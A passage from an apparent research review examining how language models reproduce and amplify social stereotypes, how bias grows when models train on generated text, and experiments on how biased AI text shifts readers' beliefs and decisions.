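Models don't overcorrect in every kind of text. Nield (2026), in *'Virtually Absent'*, reports that AI models include almost no female characters in children's stories. A developer could therefore find too many women in stories about work and too few in stories for children, and increasing the number of women everywhere would make the first problem worse.

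### Which candidates models choose

Hiring experiments can give opposite results partly because researchers ask different questions. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 write short profiles of a white and a Black candidate, then recommend one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial one. It more often recommended the Black candidate for the secretarial job, and it similarly disfavoured applicants with Hispanic, Asian and Arabic names. But across the eight models tested, decisions about sexual orientation favoured gay candidates, so the same kind of test can show bias for one minority and against another.

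GPT-4's decisions were less biased when the researchers gave it only one profile and asked for a yes or no. It approved of women studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100%. Small differences matter more in a direct comparison. A model that rates two applicants at 8.1 and 8.0 out of 10 would accept both if it assessed them separately, but would choose the higher-rated one every time if it could accept only one.

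An employer who asks whether each applicant is qualified may therefore see little bias in a model that is clearly biased when it ranks them. Scoring applicants separately doesn't guarantee fairness, though, since ChatGPT rated older men above women when it scored résumés. Bai and colleagues designed their decision tasks to match the stereotypes in their word test, and real employers rarely ask a model to divide two jobs between two invented people.

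Whether a model stereotypes also depends on the information it receives. *Les IA GPT-4o, Gemini et Claude jugent les visages* reports that the three models judge some faces as more competent or trustworthy without good reason, and that these impressions influence their hiring choices. A test that changes only the names on résumés would not detect this bias.

A model can even acquire a bias while making decisions. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied models that make repeated choices and learn from the results. If the first few hires from one group do well, a model may keep hiring from that group and never learn that people from other groups would have done equally well. Telling the models to be fair changed little, but offering a bonus for diverse hiring made them far less biased.

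## What happens to bias when models train on generated text?

People publish chatbot text on websites, and companies collect web pages to train new models. Because generated text is hard to tell from human writing, a new model learns from both in the same way. If an earlier model's text overrepresents a stereotype, the new model learns that inflated frequency and may increase it further.

In the invented country, women are 20% of the managers in human-written text. Suppose each new model trains on stories by the model before it. At a sampling temperature of 1, women's share stays at 20% on average. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds in every round:

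| Stories by | Trained only on generated text | Half the training text is human |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 5.9% women | 5.9% women |
| Second model | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Third model | 0.0015% | 1.5% |
| Much later models | 0% | 1.4% |

Human text keeps female managers in the stories, but at far less than their original share.

### Why rare groups disappear first

*Model collapse* is the loss of rare content over repeated rounds of training on generated text. It can happen by chance alone, even when the sampler follows the model's probabilities exactly. If a model mentions a group in 1 of every 1,000 passages, a batch of 1,000 passages has a 37% chance of omitting the group. For a group mentioned in 1 of every 100 passages, the chance is 0.004%. The next model can't learn about a group missing from its training text, so without human text the loss is permanent. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) points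 out that a limited sample cuts off rare items even when nobody removes them deliberately.

Groups still represented after one round of training can become rarer in later rounds. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, describe repeated training as a random walk in which smaller samples cause larger steps. They prove that, under mild conditions, the sample must grow every round to prevent collapse. But *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) calculates that, in very simple models, relatively frequent words may survive a very large number of rounds.

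When models train on generated text, a group's risk of disappearing from the data by chance depends on the number of passages about it, not its share of the text. A classifier identified only about 0.07% of the C4 dataset as African American Language, but that is still some 255,000 pages. Chance alone would take a long time to remove it, but samplers that favour common wording and filters that discard dialect could do so much faster.

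### When bias stops growing

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out when such a loop settles down. In their setting, each round adds m new examples from people and k from the current model to a growing dataset. Let δ be the largest difference between a model's bias and the bias of its training data, for example in the share of women. If δ doesn't grow as the dataset does, the total amplification never exceeds

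δ × (m + k) / m

In a simplified case, each training set contains m parts human-written text and k parts generated text, so a fraction r = k/(m + k) is generated. Every model adds an error of at most δ, and a fraction r of the accumulated error carries over into the next training set. The total error is then at most δ + rδ + r²δ + …, which equals δ/(1 − r), or δ(m + k)/m. If people wrote half the text, the limit is 2δ. If they wrote a fifth, it is 5δ, and if they wrote none, there is no limit.

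In the invented country, a temperature of 0.5 can change a group's share by at most 15 percentage points in one round. With half human text, the total change can therefore be at most 30 points. The actual fall is 18.6 points, from 20% to 1.4%.

The feedback loop is stable if models copy their training data closely. If they don't, human text helps much less. Taori and Hashimoto tested this on a system that labels people in photographs. For activities mostly associated with women, 70% of the people in the original data were female, but the first model labelled 90% as female. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when models supplied four fifths of the new labels and 95% when they supplied half. For activities associated with men, the share of people labelled male also rose.

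In the text experiment, GPT-2 completed sentences and supplied four fifths of the new examples. With top-p sampling, toxic completions stayed at 14.5%. With beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, they fell by about 3 points, although 23% of the original text was toxic. A loop can therefore make text either less harmful or more harmful. Beam search also made the text increasingly repetitive, with the average number of quotation marks rising from 2.5 to 5.7.

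Today's chatbots may be closer to the unstable case, because Jang and colleagues found a collapse to a single answer, which means δ is large even at a temperature of 1.

Rarity doesn't fully determine which group disappears. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained chains of image generators, each on its predecessor's pictures. With CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the minority gender fell to 0% of the output within ten generations. With FairFace, another dataset of faces, the pictures deteriorated but the balance between groups held. A program assigned the faces to groups, though, and it may have misclassified badly degraded ones. Mixing in an equal amount of real data greatly slowed the collapse.

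### The fairness collapse experiment

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) reports a test of whether gender bias grows in a language model trained on its own text. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. Then, in each of five rounds, they had the model write new biographies and trained it on them.

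The researchers generated the biographies in two ways. In *seeded* generation, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so about 52% of the text was generated. In *few-shot* generation, the model was given three real biographies from a profession and wrote a new one. The researchers also trained the model in two ways. *Recursive* training kept training the same model each round, while *iterative* training restarted from the same earlier version, so only the generated text carried over from one round to the next.

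To measure bias, they showed the model real biographies and asked which of two professions fitted, such as nurse or physician. The *equal-opportunity gap* compares the model's accuracy for men and women in the same profession:

gap = √[Σ (accuracy for men − accuracy for women)² / 28]

The sum covers the 28 professions. Squaring keeps gaps in opposite directions from cancelling out and gives large gaps extra weight. The table shows the gap in percentage points. Round 0 is the model after its first training on human text. The human-only model then trained on the same real biographies four more times.

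| Round | Human text only | Recursive, seeded | Recursive, few-shot | Iterative, seeded | Iterative, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 |
| 1 | 12.57 | 15.84 | 16.36 | 17.51 | 16.39 |
| 2 | 11.31 | 15.37 | 18.82 | 17.40 | 16.44 |
| 3 | 12.44 | 15.90 | 15.64 | 14.15 | 18.15 |
| 4 | 12.57 | 20.37 | 13.93 | 18.34 | 19.66 |
| 5 | – | 19.38 | 13.45 | 17.92 | 18.90 |

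Generated text raised the gap in every version, but in recursive few-shot training it later fell almost back to where it started.

### Does bias grow before quality falls?

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that it does, and the first-round results support them. The gap rose by 2.7 to 4.3 points, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed within 1.6 points of the original 42.1%. But the two few-shot versions had nearly identical results for each profession in that round, so they hardly count as separate evidence.

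Quality also fell in later rounds of recursive training. MMLU scores dropped to 32.1% for seeded text and to 24.6%, about the level of random guessing, for few-shot text. The few-shot gap shrank back to 13.45, but the model's accuracy at recognising professions fell from 80% to 72%, so the gap probably shrank because the model was getting worse rather than fairer.

The researchers also cite an improvement in *perplexity*, a measure of how hard a text is for the model to predict, from 16.07 to 10.55 in recursive seeded training. But they measured it on each round's own training text, and a model's output can become easier to predict just by becoming more uniform. Perplexity also improved with human text, as the model repeatedly saw the same biographies.

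The human-only comparison is more informative. After four extra rounds, the model trained only on human text scored 34.6% on MMLU, hardly better than the recursive seeded model's 33.8%. Most of the lost knowledge therefore came from repeated training on a narrow set of biographies, whether people or a model wrote them. The bias gap, however, was 12.57 for the human-only model and 20.37 for the recursive seeded model. This is good evidence that generated text increased the bias, but much weaker evidence that rising bias is an early warning of falling quality.

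The other bias measures give conflicting results. In recursive seeded training, one score, based on how differently the model treats stereotypes about women and men, doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. CrowS-Pairs, which pairs a stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped one, showed no clear trend. The model preferred the stereotype in 57.8% of pairs at the start, 61.3% after one round and 55.6% after five.

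A few professions also strongly influence the overall gap. In the recursive seeded version, lawyers and nurses account for about two thirds of the increase in the squared gaps. The gap in the model's accuracy between men and women grew from 21 to 49 points for lawyers, favouring men, and from 9 to 43 points for nurses, favouring women. For fashion models, the gap switched from favouring women to favouring men between the last two rounds. The tables give no margins of error, so it's hard to know how much of this would recur in another run.

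These results concern how the model classifies real biographies, which matters if an employer uses it to sort applicants. They don't show whether the biographies it writes became more stereotyped.

In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested political bias by having Llama3.1-8B continue news articles and training it on the results. Each round, they also reduced the share of left-leaning articles to imitate users who abandon a model that serves them badly. After three rounds, the share of continuations that a classifier judged right-leaning had risen from 56% to 71%, while the model's MMLU score had fallen only from 58.2% to 56.5%. The same reduction with human-written text raised the right-leaning share only to 60%, so most of the rise came from the generated text.

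Even here, a score for coherent writing fell from 2.54 to 2.28 out of 3 in the first round. General knowledge tests can miss both problems. In a separate mathematics test, the accuracy gap between easy and hard problems shrank as overall performance fell, much like the gap in Proskurina and colleagues' few-shot version.

### How closely do these loops resemble real training?

Bias in generated text doesn't necessarily grow when models are repeatedly trained on it. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models traits such as misanthropy or superstitious optimism, rather than stereotypes about groups, and repeatedly trained fresh copies on the output. When the output consisted of documents, the trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials, and growth usually made the text less coherent. With chat answers, changing only the random numbers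 used in sampling and training was often enough to remove the growth.

Preference training was the exception. When the researchers kept updating the same model to prefer its own recent answers over those of the original model, traits grew reliably and the text often stayed coherent. Restarting from the original model each time mostly prevented this. The formula for post-training explains the difference. In the earlier example where 52.5% of raters prefer a female manager, one round raises women's share from 20% to 40%. Each further round that starts from the tuned model multiplies the odds by the same factor, giving 65% and then 83%. If every round restarts from the original model, the share stays at 40%.

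A company that repeatedly updates one chatbot on user ratings is at greater risk than one that trains a new model on a fresh collection of web pages, partly because the web keeps its older human writing. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a statistical model to show that collapse is unavoidable with generated text alone, but avoidable if the amount of generated text stays below a limit. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) notes later arguments that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and that collapse may be weaker in realistic training.

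A model can avoid collapse and still become more biased. Wang and colleagues found that keeping all the earlier data, including the human articles, slowed the growth of political bias but didn't stop it. Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification* describes a similar result for GPT-2, whose political bias kept growing even when the researchers controlled collapse.

Proskurina and colleagues' training set had about 2 million tokens, while the corpus for the first OLMo model had 3 trillion. Their model also trained on its own output, with every biography going into the next round unfiltered. On the web, text comes from many models, and people choose what to publish. Their choices could weaken or strengthen a stereotype. Taori and Hashimoto's limit also assumes that people's writing stays the same, which may not hold if what they read influences them.

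How training on generated text changes bias depends on what models write now. Publishing OLMo 3's stories would tend to raise women's share in future training text, while publishing the stories that Shieh and colleagues collected would make star students called Juan or Ahmed even rarer.

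## Why do readers treat generated text as neutral fact?

Campbell and colleagues warned about people who interpret samples "as an objective truth". That phrase covers two beliefs, that a text is correct and that it is free of prejudice. Someone who expects a chatbot to get dates wrong may still assume that its text is unprejudiced.

Several features of generated text could encourage these beliefs. The text is fluent and sounds confident. It has no visible author with a stake in the subject. It often gives a single answer where a search engine would list many, and it sometimes appears above the search results. It also comes from a machine, and people may think machines have no prejudices. There is good evidence for the effect of some of these features but little for others.

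### Fluent and confident wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell from a model's wording that its answer is wrong. The researchers showed 301 Americans 40 questions each, some multiple-choice and some trivia, with a model's answer and usually an explanation. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers also recorded the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, which participants never saw.

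They summarised the results with *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows the results for explanations in the models' usual style.

| Model | Answers that were right | AUC, model's probabilities | AUC, readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
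| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but very little of it reached the readers. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also thought the models were more accurate than they were. The size of that overestimate depends partly on the choice of questions, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models were unsure. The models therefore probably failed more often than readers had reason to expect. Newer models would get more of the questions right, but that wouldn't make readers any better at spotting the remaining errors.

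In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length and wording of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Readers had more confidence in the long ones but were no better at telling right answers from wrong. They were also much less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am somewhat sure".

A possible remedy is therefore to make a model's wording match its probabilities. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match. Readers' estimates became clearly more accurate, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most readers knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer even when they had reason to doubt the model's. They chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they overruled it, they were right 33%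 of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions, so it was reasonable for them to defer to it.

None of the questions tested beliefs about stereotypes. But the manager who asks a chatbot what Marlanders are like is in much the same position as these participants, because she has little except the wording to judge the answer by.

### What a single answer hides

A reader who sees one sample does not see the alternatives or their probabilities. In the invented country, a model that gives "he" a probability of 80% and one that gives it 51% can both write the same sentence about a male manager, and the reader cannot tell from that sentence how likely "she" was.

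One sample is also weak evidence about the model. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the model makes 50% of managers male or 80% of them. After one story about a man, the probability that the figure is 80% is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 62%

Ten stories, eight about men and two about women, would raise it to 87%. Few people ask the same question ten times, and the sampling settings can mislead even those who do. At a temperature of 0.5, more than half of the batches of ten stories contain no women. With greedy decoding, every answer is the same, and a reader could easily mistake that for certainty.

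Showing readers the probabilities would solve only part of the problem. A model might give "he" an 80% probability in a sentence about a manager when 70% of the country's managers are men. A reader who saw the 80% might mistake it for a labour statistic.

A newspaper article, like a chatbot's answer, is only one of many versions that could have been written. But the article has a byline, a publisher and a date, and search results list it beside articles by other people who may disagree. A chatbot that merges these sources into one paragraph can remove the signs of disagreement. That is a good reason to expect its answer to seem more settled than it is, but it doesn't show how much more readers believe it.

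Placement may also make generated text seem more credible. For many searches, Google puts its AI Overviews, or generated summaries, above the ordinary links. In August 2026, some of these summaries gave overtly racist advice about being alone with members of certain groups, as Tangermann and Christian (2026) reported in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) describes growing use of chatbots and some adoption of AI summaries. A place at the top of the page brings a text more readers, but figures on use can't show whether those readers find it more credible there than they would lower down.

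### Why a first answer can be hard to correct

Celeste Kidd, a psychologist, and Abeba Birhane, an AI researcher, argued in the journal Science in 2023 that chatbots combine several conditions under which people form stubborn beliefs. From early childhood, people learn more readily from someone who seems confident and knowledgeable. Human speakers reveal their doubts by saying "I think", hesitating or correcting themselves, while generative models produce fluent answers without such signals. People are also quick to see intentions where there are none, and in a classic experiment they read motives into the movements of simple geometric shapes. Kidd and Birhane therefore expect people to treat a chatbot as a knowledgeable speaker and to adopt what it tells them faster and with more certainty.

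Repetition strengthens the effect. The more often people meet a false statement, the more they believe it, even when it contradicts something they already know. Chatbots built into search engines and phones make these encounters more frequent. Many models share some of the harmful associations that Le Jeune and colleagues found, so a reader who checks a claim with a different chatbot may just see it repeated.

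People ask questions when they are unsure, which is when they are most open to influence. Even a wrong answer reduces their uncertainty and curiosity, and they then give less weight to later evidence. Fixing a model after someone reports a stereotype doesn't correct the beliefs of people who have already read it, and they may pass those beliefs on. Kidd and Birhane therefore reject the usual defence that people make mistakes too. They consider the rate of human error the wrong baseline because conversations between people contain signals of doubt that chatbot answers lack.

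The argument draws on established research about learning, but most of that research did not involve chatbots, and the two-page article reports no new experiment. Kidd and Birhane called for studies that measure how knowledgeable users think a system is and how far they trust its output. Their premise that generative models have no representation of uncertainty and can't communicate its absence now looks too strong. Steyvers and colleagues found usable information about uncertainty in the models' probabilities, and readers responded when the wording expressed that uncertainty. The missing signals therefore result from how companies build and present chatbots, which they could change.

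The argument also applies less well when the reader already has firm views on the question. Someone who asks a chatbot about a group she has lived among all her life is not uncertain in the way Kidd and Birhane describe.

### No visible author and no apparent prejudice

Readers often discount a text when they know that its author has something to gain. A chatbot's answer has no byline, and readers can't see the decisions that shaped it, such as which pages a filter removed. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), 46% of people across 32 countries said they would trust a generative AI tool less if advertisers on the platform influenced its answers. This suggests that part of their present trust depends on not seeing who has something to gain, though the evidence is indirect because people were predicting their own reactions after a pollster had mentioned advertisers.

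Research on decision-making algorithms has tested more directly whether people believe machines are unprejudiced. Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found that people were less likely to see bias in a decision that disadvantaged women or a racial group when an algorithm, rather than a person, had made it. Participants believed that algorithms apply the same rules to everyone and ignore who is being judged. Members of stigmatised groups showed the same pattern.

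According to Bonezzi and Ostinelli, the belief that an algorithm is impartial led people to judge it less harshly, endorse stereotypes, and be less willing to act against possible discrimination. If an impartial judge keeps rejecting women, the fault seems to lie with the women. Readers who applied the same reasoning to text would treat a chatbot's habit of describing Marlanders as fruit pickers as evidence about Marlanders.

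In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues measured the difference. Participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women as software engineers, because the first stage of its selection process gave women lower ratings than men. Half read that an algorithm had given the ratings, and half that a human resources specialist had. They then rated their agreement with statements from 0 to 100. The figures for outrage come from a second, larger experiment with the same story.

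| Average rating | Algorithm | Human specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminated against women | 80 | 89 |
| Was motivated by prejudice | 54 | 72 |
| Was objective | 51 | 25 |
| Participant's moral outrage | 61 | 73 |

The weaker impression of a prejudiced motive statistically explained the lower outrage at algorithms. Bigman and colleagues first ran the experiment with 240 people and found no significant difference in outrage, so they registered a plan to enlarge the sample and then found a significant difference among 770. Adding participants after seeing a result makes a false positive more likely, but five further experiments on race, age and gender also found less outrage at algorithms. The difference was smallest in the largest experiment, which recruited 1,503 people in Britain.

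With an average rating of 80 out of 100, participants still clearly judged that the algorithm had discriminated, and their rating of 51 for objectivity is in the middle of the scale. They gave the algorithm some benefit of the doubt even though they had read that an audit found discrimination. Chatbot readers get no audit, so they can more easily assume that the text is impartial.

Other experiments have found the opposite. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster, reports four studies with 1,252 participants, who thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who committed the same discriminatory act. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (2026) may help reconcile these results. Across four experiments and an analysis of existing data, members of groups protected by discrimination law reacted more negatively when an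 algorithm seemed to sort people into social categories as a human would. People may judge an algorithm more harshly when they imagine it noticing who is a woman than when they imagine it applying a formula.

Telling people where an algorithm's bias comes from may not change their minds. In an experiment with 716 participants, *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (2025) found that explaining how hiring algorithms learn from past human decisions had no effect on people's views. Campbell and colleagues worried about readers who don't fully consider the biases in the original data, but this result gives little reason to expect that a short note about training data would help such readers much.

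All these studies concern decisions about applicants and similar cases. Readers may not assume that a paragraph of prose is as impartial as a star rating, because the rating looks like a calculation and the prose looks like something a person wrote.

### Chatbots that seem human

In experiments on a sexist stereotype, making a chatbot more humanlike increased some readers' trust in it. This suggests that people don't trust chatbots only because machines seem impartial.

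*Stereo-Typing* (Williams-Ceci, Zalmanson and colleagues, 2025) describes a 990-participant experiment with a chatbot that claimed men outperform women in mathematics. Women believed the stereotype more when an animation made the chatbot appear to be typing, and this effect was associated with how human the chatbot seemed.

Williams-Ceci, Minkowitz and colleagues (2026) then narrowed the finding in *Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots Increase Belief In a Sexist Stereotype Among Conservative Women*, which reports two experiments with 2,065 American adults. They preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting the data. Politically conservative women rated the stereotype as more accurate when the chatbot had lifelike features. The full abstract, *Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots Reinforce the Credibility of a Sexist Stereotype*, reports that liberal women and conservative men did not. The researchers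 suggest that conservative women were more disposed to accept the stereotype and also felt it threatened their identity as women.

The latest version, *Humanlike AI Can Strengthen Women's Belief in Sexist Stereotypes*, covers four experiments with 2,774 people. Making the chatbot seem human still didn't increase the mathematics stereotype's effect on liberal women. But in the final experiment, the chatbot asserted a different gender stereotype, one that liberals are more inclined to believe, and it influenced liberal women indirectly, through their impression that the chatbot has a mind and deserves trust. An indirect effect can show up in the statistics even when average belief hardly changes, so this is weaker evidence than the result for conservative women. Still, it suggests that the earlier result isn't peculiar to conservatives. People may be most easily influenced by stereotypes they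 already find plausible.

These experiments compare a more humanlike chatbot with a less humanlike one that makes the same claim. They show that presentation can make a stereotype more believable, but not that the chatbot's text created the belief. The results also fit Kidd and Birhane's prediction that people are more easily persuaded by something that seems to have a mind.

People may even associate a faceless system with a race. In *The Perceived Whiteness of Artificial Intelligence* (Journal of Personality and Social Psychology), Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2026) asked Americans which racial or ethnic group they associated with each of six technologies, including chatbots, robots, self-driving cars and AI in general. Dolan (2026) reports the results in *People project a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence, study finds*. The 459 participants in the first study, equally divided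 among White, Black, Asian and Hispanic people, chose White for 72% of the technologies on average. In the second study, 465 other participants could write any answer. They named a race for 75% of the technologies, and 71% of those answers were White, so White was the answer for about 53% of all the technologies. Participants of every racial background showed this pattern.

The question prompts people to think of a race, even when they answer in an empty text box, so the studies can't show that users have one in mind when they read a chatbot's answer. Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?* describes a similar dispute over whether the racial biases people show towards humanoid robots in the laboratory persist outside it.

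The association correlated with greater trust in AI recommendations, but that link could have other causes, such as a general respect for technology. A comparison that changed only the description of a system provides stronger evidence. Participants gave the system less intellectually demanding work when told its training data came from Black and Latino adults than when told the data came from White adults or not told the source. They thus seem to have given an unspecified source the same standing as a White one.

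Gamez-Djokic and Waytz suggest that Whiteness is often an unstated default in Western cultures and that people associate it with intelligence and technical skill. In many earlier American studies, people judged White speakers more objective than non-White speakers who delivered the same message. If readers perceive a chatbot as White, some of its apparent neutrality comes from the authority they already give to the majority, and they may give the same authority to its descriptions of minorities.

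### Do people trust AI answers at all?

Most people tell pollsters that they don't trust AI very much. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 American adults in March. Only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, while 49% said some of the time and 27% said hardly ever. Young adults were more trusting than old ones, but even in Generation Z only 26% trusted it at least most of the time.

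Other surveys also find distrust of AI. In the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), more than half of over 48,000 respondents in 47 countries were unwilling to trust AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that attitudes have worsened as familiarity has grown. Dellinger (2026) reports in *Survey Finds Americans See AI as Comparable to Humans* that nearly three in four Americans in the Gallup survey had little or no trust in companies to use AI responsibly. But people can distrust the companies and still respect the answers, since growing numbers in the same survey thought AI was at least as good as people at tasks such as giving financial advice.

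These figures are evidence against the claim that the public regards generated text as objective truth, but they don't show that readers are safe from being misled by it. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, while trust barely changed. People evidently use AI answers even though they don't generally trust them.

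Trusting AI "some of the time" is also sensible only for people who can tell when to trust it, and the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments mostly couldn't. A reader who is generally suspicious of AI may check a surprising date but still accept a description of a minority that matches what she already half believes. Pollsters asked about accuracy or responsible use, so their results can't show whether she thinks the description is prejudiced.

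Labelling text as AI-made may not be enough to turn this general suspicion into caution about a particular answer. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* describes an experiment in which people who read news about AI tended to mistrust it, whatever they knew about it beforehand, but they were not reading text that AI had written. Steyvers and colleagues' participants knew that the answers came from a language model, but they still overestimated its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Distrust of AI helps even less when readers don't know that they are reading its output, for example because someone has copied it onto a web page or into an email.

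## Does biased generated text change what people believe and decide?

Someone who distrusts chatbots in general can still pick up a stereotype from one. To test for this, researchers randomly assign people to see different text, or no text, and compare what they then believe or decide. The experiments closest to Campbell and colleagues' warning use generated descriptions of people. Others use history summaries, writing suggestions, pictures, or advice about whom to interview and when to call the police.

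### Gender stereotypes in first impressions

Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, ran four experiments with 782 people in total. Each participant first saw photographs of 12 men and 12 women and chose words from a short list to describe each person's character. Other people had already rated every word on a five-point scale, where a low score meant that it fitted the female stereotype and a high score that it fitted the male one. The researchers then calculated

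bias = average score of words chosen for men − average score of words chosen for women

A participant who ignored gender would score about 0. Every group scored above 0 in this first phase, which served as the baseline.

In the second phase, participants described 24 new faces with help from what the researchers called an AI. In the first two experiments, the researchers chose in advance which two of the six available words would be highlighted as recommendations. One group always got stereotypical recommendations, while another always got masculine words for women and feminine words for men. Participants could ignore the recommendations.

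Stereotypical advice raised participants' bias above the baseline. The opposite advice reversed the bias, so participants who received it described women in more masculine terms than men. A second experiment with 191 people from a different recruitment site showed the same pattern. The two groups ended up 2.59 standard deviations apart, a very large difference for a psychology experiment.

In the last two experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote a description of about 30 words for each face, based on three traits the researchers supplied. They pushed the model to use the exact trait words in the third experiment and let it paraphrase in the fourth. Both kinds of text amplified or reversed the baseline bias, depending on the traits. The table shows participants' bias in the second phase as a share of the bias in the advice.

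| Experiment | Form of the advice | Stereotypical advice | Opposite advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highlighted words | 37% | 21% |
| 2 | Highlighted words | 46% | 29% |
| 3 | GPT-3.5 text with exact trait words | 51% | 45% |
| 4 | GPT-3.5 text with freer wording | 51% | 40% |

Allan and colleagues conclude that advice against a stereotype spreads less well than advice that supports it, although the difference was statistically significant only in the first two experiments. Their measure may also exaggerate the difference because it doesn't subtract participants' starting bias, which stereotypical advice adds to and the opposite advice must first cancel. If the starting bias in the second experiment was 8.5% of the bias in the advice, an equal shift of 37.5% in both groups would produce the 46% and 29% in the table.

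Participants resisted advice that went against gender stereotypes mainly when it was about men. They accepted masculine words for women as readily as feminine ones, but they accepted feminine words for men less often than masculine ones. GPT models showed a similar imbalance in Fulgu and Capraro's experiments.

Neutral descriptions removed any detectable bias in the third experiment but not in the fourth, where participants chose the neutral traits less often. Developers therefore can't assume that removing stereotypes from a model's text will also remove readers' own stereotypes.

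All the faces belonged to young White adults, and the experiments tested only gender stereotypes. A stranger's face reveals little about character, so participants had hardly any evidence to weigh against the advice. The advice was always on the screen when they answered, so the results show that they used it, but not whether they believed the stereotype more strongly once the advice was gone.

### Slanted summaries without false statements

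Text can influence readers even when every statement in it is true. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and of 1968 student protests demanding courses on the history and culture of people of colour. The summaries came from Wikipedia or GPT-4o, and those from GPT-4o had either the model's default framing or a deliberately liberal or conservative one.

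Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether school curricula should promote social justice. They answered on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
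| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

A difference of 0.14 standard deviations is small. If opinions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the default summaries would be more liberal than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54% of the time.

The default summaries were factually accurate, so fact-checking would not have caught their slant, which came from emphasis and wording. The slant moved readers towards liberal positions on issues that included a campaign by minority students, so a model's slant does not necessarily work against minorities.

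The evidence for the default summaries is fragile. Shu and colleagues found no significant effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives when they analyzed each group separately, and a further analysis moderately supported there being no effect. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but the overall result needs to be replicated. Wikipedia, the comparison text, is also not a neutral standard. Because every group read something, the experiment can't show whether GPT-4o moved readers to the left or Wikipedia moved them to the right.

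The deliberately slanted summaries had clearer effects. The liberal version moved all three groups, including conservatives, by about 0.2 points. The conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives. In the experiments with humanlike chatbots, people also seemed most open to stereotypes they already found plausible. But the conservatives' response to the liberal summaries shows that readers can move towards a view they don't share.

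### Writing suggestions

People also see generated text while they write, when an email program or word processor offers to finish their sentences. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant changed both the opinions in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

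Several of the same researchers tested this further in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, Science Advances, 2026). Dolan (2026) describes its two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. One group wrote without help. A second group got suggestions from GPT-3.5, each about 24 words long and in favour of the tests, and could accept one by pressing a key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

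People who received the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote without help. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the arguments don't explain the whole shift. One reason may be that, as *Reactive Writers* (2026) found, people who write with AI spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on evaluating and developing the ones on the screen.

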